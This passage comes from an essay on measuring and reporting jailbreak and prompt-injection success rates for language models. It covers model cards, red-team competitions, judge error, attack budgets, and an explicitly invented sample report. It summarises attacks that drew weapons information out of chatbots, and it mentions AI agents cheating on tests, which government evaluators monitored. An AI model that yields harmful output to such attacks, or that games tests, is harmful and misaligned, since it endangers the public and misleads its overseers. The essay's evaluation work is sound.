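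The same card gives less detail about direct misuse. Anthropic sent 61 malicious coding requests to Opus 5, ten times each, and reports a refusal rate of 89%, so about 67 of the 610 attempts didn't end in a refusal. Those 67 could all have come from seven requests, or every request could have produced at least one, and the published rate would be the same.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, gives the chance of a break in one attempt for chemical and biological misuse. For biological misuse, the chance was 2.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. These figures don't show how fast the risk grows with repeated attempts.

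Gray Swan reports total counts for its November 2026 public competition. Participants sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models and achieved 157,308 breaks, or 2.8% of messages. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants, about 26%, broke any model. Participants sent more than 1,200 messages each on average, and if every message had a 2.8% chance of success, anyone who sent that many would almost certainly have succeeded. Either many people gave up early or a skilled minority produced most of the breaks.

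Other evaluators use different budgets, or measure the budget in money. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cisco's researchers got biological-weapons information from major chatbots within five turns of conversation, with success rates of up to 88%. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) estimates what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak a model reliably for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted. Measuring the budget in money allows comparison between attacks whose attempts differ in length, and requiring reliability means that a single lucky success isn't enough. Sol did much less well on the prompt-injection benchmark, but resisting a malicious web page is a different ability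 from resisting a malicious user.

*AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) describes a draft benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. Its main figure, the Resilience Gap, is the share of safe responses to plain prompts minus the share when the benchmark adds known jailbreaks. A gap of 10 points could mean that the safe share fell from 99% to 89%, which makes unsafe responses eleven times as common, or from 60% to 50%, which makes them only a quarter more common. Goel and colleagues also grade the model in both conditions, so readers can tell these cases apart. The draft results cover only open-weight models and don't name them.

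Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) combines four public tests and one adversarial test into a single index that rewards models for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The index is convenient for someone choosing a model, but it can't show which of the two a model does well.

Two government bodies report judge error in useful ways, although their results are about AI agents that cheat on tests. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimates how often its automated monitor misses cheating by running the monitor on cases that people had already identified, and it treats its results as lower bounds. NIST had people check every case of successful cheating it reports, but warns that its tool may have missed others. It also warns that the number of samples varies between models and tasks, which matters for any count of models that failed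 at least once.

### When two rates can be compared

*Comparison requires valid measurement* argues that an attack success rate is only an estimate of the probability that a certain kind of attack, on requests from a certain population and under certain conditions, produces truly undesirable output. Two measured rates can support a claim about which model is safer if those probabilities are worth comparing, which the paper calls conceptual coherence, and if each rate is a valid measurement of its probability.

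The paper takes its example of an attack with 392 attempts from a study of a Llama 2 model. That study reported a success rate of 89% for the attack and 31% for one that got a single response per request. To test how much repetition could achieve without a jailbreak, the paper sent 160 unaltered requests to a smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a high temperature, and 83% of the requests produced at least one hit. In another study, the best of 17 jailbreaks reached 88% on that model with about 50 attempts, though with a different judge.

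Using the same judge for two models doesn't make the measurements valid. In one of the paper's examples, two models each fail on half the attempts, and the judge labels 80% of the responses correctly for both. But the judge makes more false hits on one model and more misses on the other, so the measured rates are 60% and 46%. If every request had the same chance of a hit, the MRRs would be about 0.77 and 0.66, when both should be 0.69.

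The test requests can also be invalid. The paper examined ten requests about political activities that another study had treated as forbidden by OpenAI's policy. Answering would clearly break the policy for only one, while seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. A model could therefore get a bad score for answering questions it was permitted to answer.

An MRR has to meet all these conditions, and the order of attempts has to match too. Different budgets are the easiest problem to fix. A request still unbroken after N attempts can have a reciprocal rank of at most 1/(N + 1), so a larger budget can't raise the MRR by more than the unbroken share divided by N + 1. If half the requests are unbroken, that limit is 0.045 after ten attempts and 0.005 after a hundred. A tester who has the first-hit ranks from the longer search can also recalculate its MRR at the shorter budget by scoring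 later hits as 0.

Differences in how testers order the attempts are a much worse problem. If each of 100 attempts has a 1% chance of a hit, a tester who keeps the original order would report an MRR of about 0.04, while one who sorts every hit to the top would report 0.63 for the same model. Readers could reconcile the two scores only if they had a record of the original order.

The stopping rule often doesn't affect the reciprocal rank, because attempts after the first hit can't change that hit's rank. It does matter if testers abandon requests that look hopeless, or if a false hit ends a search, because those requests get less than the stated budget. The score also depends on whether testers count conversations or messages. If the first hit comes at the end of the third five-message conversation, the reciprocal rank is 1/3 when they count conversations and 1/15 when they count messages,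 as Gray Swan does in its competition.

The paper presents its two-part condition as sufficient, and some comparisons that fail it are still informative. Anthropic points out that attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time with one attempt, while attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 2.0% of the time with 15. Extra attempts can't lower a success rate, so Opus 5 must also have the lower rate for one attempt. Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards, while other developers' public services may have included some, and that difference should also make Opus 5 look worse by comparison. It is harder to adjust for where the attacks came from. Anthropic says that Gemini 3.1 Pro's results aren't directly comparable, because that model was a target in the competition that supplied the attacks.

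None of this applies to red-teaming that aims only to show that a failure is possible, because one genuine harmful output is enough, however many attempts the search makes.

### A minimal report

A tester could give readers what they need for these comparisons in half a page. This is an **invented example**, for a model that doesn't exist:

| What to report | Invented result |
|---|---|
| Budget and stopping rule | 50 requests, 100 attempts each, no early stopping |
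| Unit and order | One message and one reply, in the order sampled, with random rewording each time |
| Requests broken within 1, 10 and 100 attempts | 3%, 9% and 32% |
| MRR | 0.054 |
| Hits among all attempts | 150 of 5,000 (3.0%), standard error 1.7 points |
| Hits per request | None for 34 requests, one for 10, five for 4 and sixty for 2 |
| Severity | 24 hits were full answers, from 5 requests |
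| Distinct failures | 9 under a published grouping rule, 4 of them seen once |
| Judge error | The judge flagged 190 completions and people confirmed 150; they found no hits in 1,000 unflagged ones |

The MRR and the success rates for 1 and 10 attempts are averages over random orders of the recorded attempts. Readers could calculate all three from the hits per request, so a report that includes that row can leave out the MRR.

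The standard error is calculated across the 50 requests. Treating all 5,000 attempts as independent would give 0.24 points, which is far too small because two requests produced 120 of the 150 hits. The judge may also have missed some hits. A check of 1,000 unflagged completions found none, which is consistent, at 95% confidence, with up to about 14 missed hits in the whole test.

Severity would be easier to compare if testers shared a scale. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes one proposed by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The scale is modelled on the standard severity ratings for software flaws, and it grades a jailbreak by the capability it gives an attacker, its scope and how easy it is to deploy. Because it grades jailbreaks rather than individual completions, it would fit best in the row for distinct failures.

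Which rows matter depends on the reader's purpose. For someone worried about a determined attacker, the relevant rows are those for larger budgets and severity. In the example, 100 attempts per request broke 16 requests and produced full answers to five. It would be useful to add an estimate of the attacker's cost.

A developer planning repairs needs to know the hits per request and the distinct failures. Fixing the two worst requests would remove 80% of the hits and cut the attempt-level rate to 0.6%, but 14 requests would still be breakable.

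The attempt-level rate is the right kind of figure for measuring ordinary users' exposure to harmful outputs, but the 3.0% here comes from the wrong prompts. The tester would need a separate run on prompts sampled from normal use, weighted by how often people send them.

### Objections to fuller reporting

Collecting complete lists takes more attempts than stopping at each first hit. In the invented test, stopping early would have taken about 3,980 attempts on average, and the complete lists took about a quarter more. The difference is much larger for a model that breaks easily, but then the tester can collect complete lists for a random sample of requests and stop early on the rest. Some developers already have the data. Anthropic's attacker makes 200 attempts at every coding scenario, so publishing the hits per scenario would require no new attempts. Human labelling may be a bigger burden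 than the extra attempts, since the invented test needs people to read 1,190 completions.

A more serious objection is that complete lists contain more dangerous text. The full invented run produces 150 harmful completions, while stopping at each first hit would have produced 16. This hardly matters for prompt injection, where a hit is an agent's action inside a test environment, but instructions for making a weapon are dangerous to keep. Deleting them, however, could hinder later checks. Goel and colleagues list logs of prompts and responses among the records auditors need, and *Comparison requires valid measurement* warns that researchers often can't correct a flawed comparison afterwards without very detailed logs.

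Testers can publish the counts without the text and restrict access to the logs. For the most dangerous subjects, they should probably stop at the first confirmed hit, even though this loses information. The loss is smallest where one answer is enough to cause the full harm, and a first-hit score is also easiest to defend in those cases.

Attempt-level rates can also sound too reassuring. Digital Applied (2026), an agency's guide to Anthropic's June card, lists a 0.41% success rate for prompt injection in coding among its key figures. The entry gives the number of attempts per scenario, 200, but omits that attacks succeeded in 11 of the 40 scenarios. This is a good reason to print both rates side by side rather than drop the attempt-level rate, because a scenario-level rate alone can hide an improvement, as it did for the probes on Opus 5.

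Repeated breaks can inflate a total. The 1,179 successful participants in Gray Swan's November competition averaged 133 breaks each, probably in part by reusing prompts that worked. A total also grows with the number of participants. Gray Swan (2025) counted 62,000 breaks in 1.8 million attempts in an earlier competition. The 2026 total is two and a half times as large, but the rate per attempt is lower, at 2.8% compared with 3.4%. Neither difference measures progress in safety, because the competitions used different models. Testers can correct for repeats by counting distinct failures, provided they publish the rule they use to group them.

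The objection I find hardest to dismiss is that more figures give developers more to choose from.

In the earlier comparison on computer use, Opus 5 had more hits and Fable 5.1 had more broken scenarios, so a developer could choose either figure for a press release. It can limit this choice by naming its main figure before the test and publishing every row each time, including the unflattering ones. Reporting only one figure wouldn't remove the choice, because the developer would still pick the figure, and readers couldn't check whether another one supported a different conclusion.
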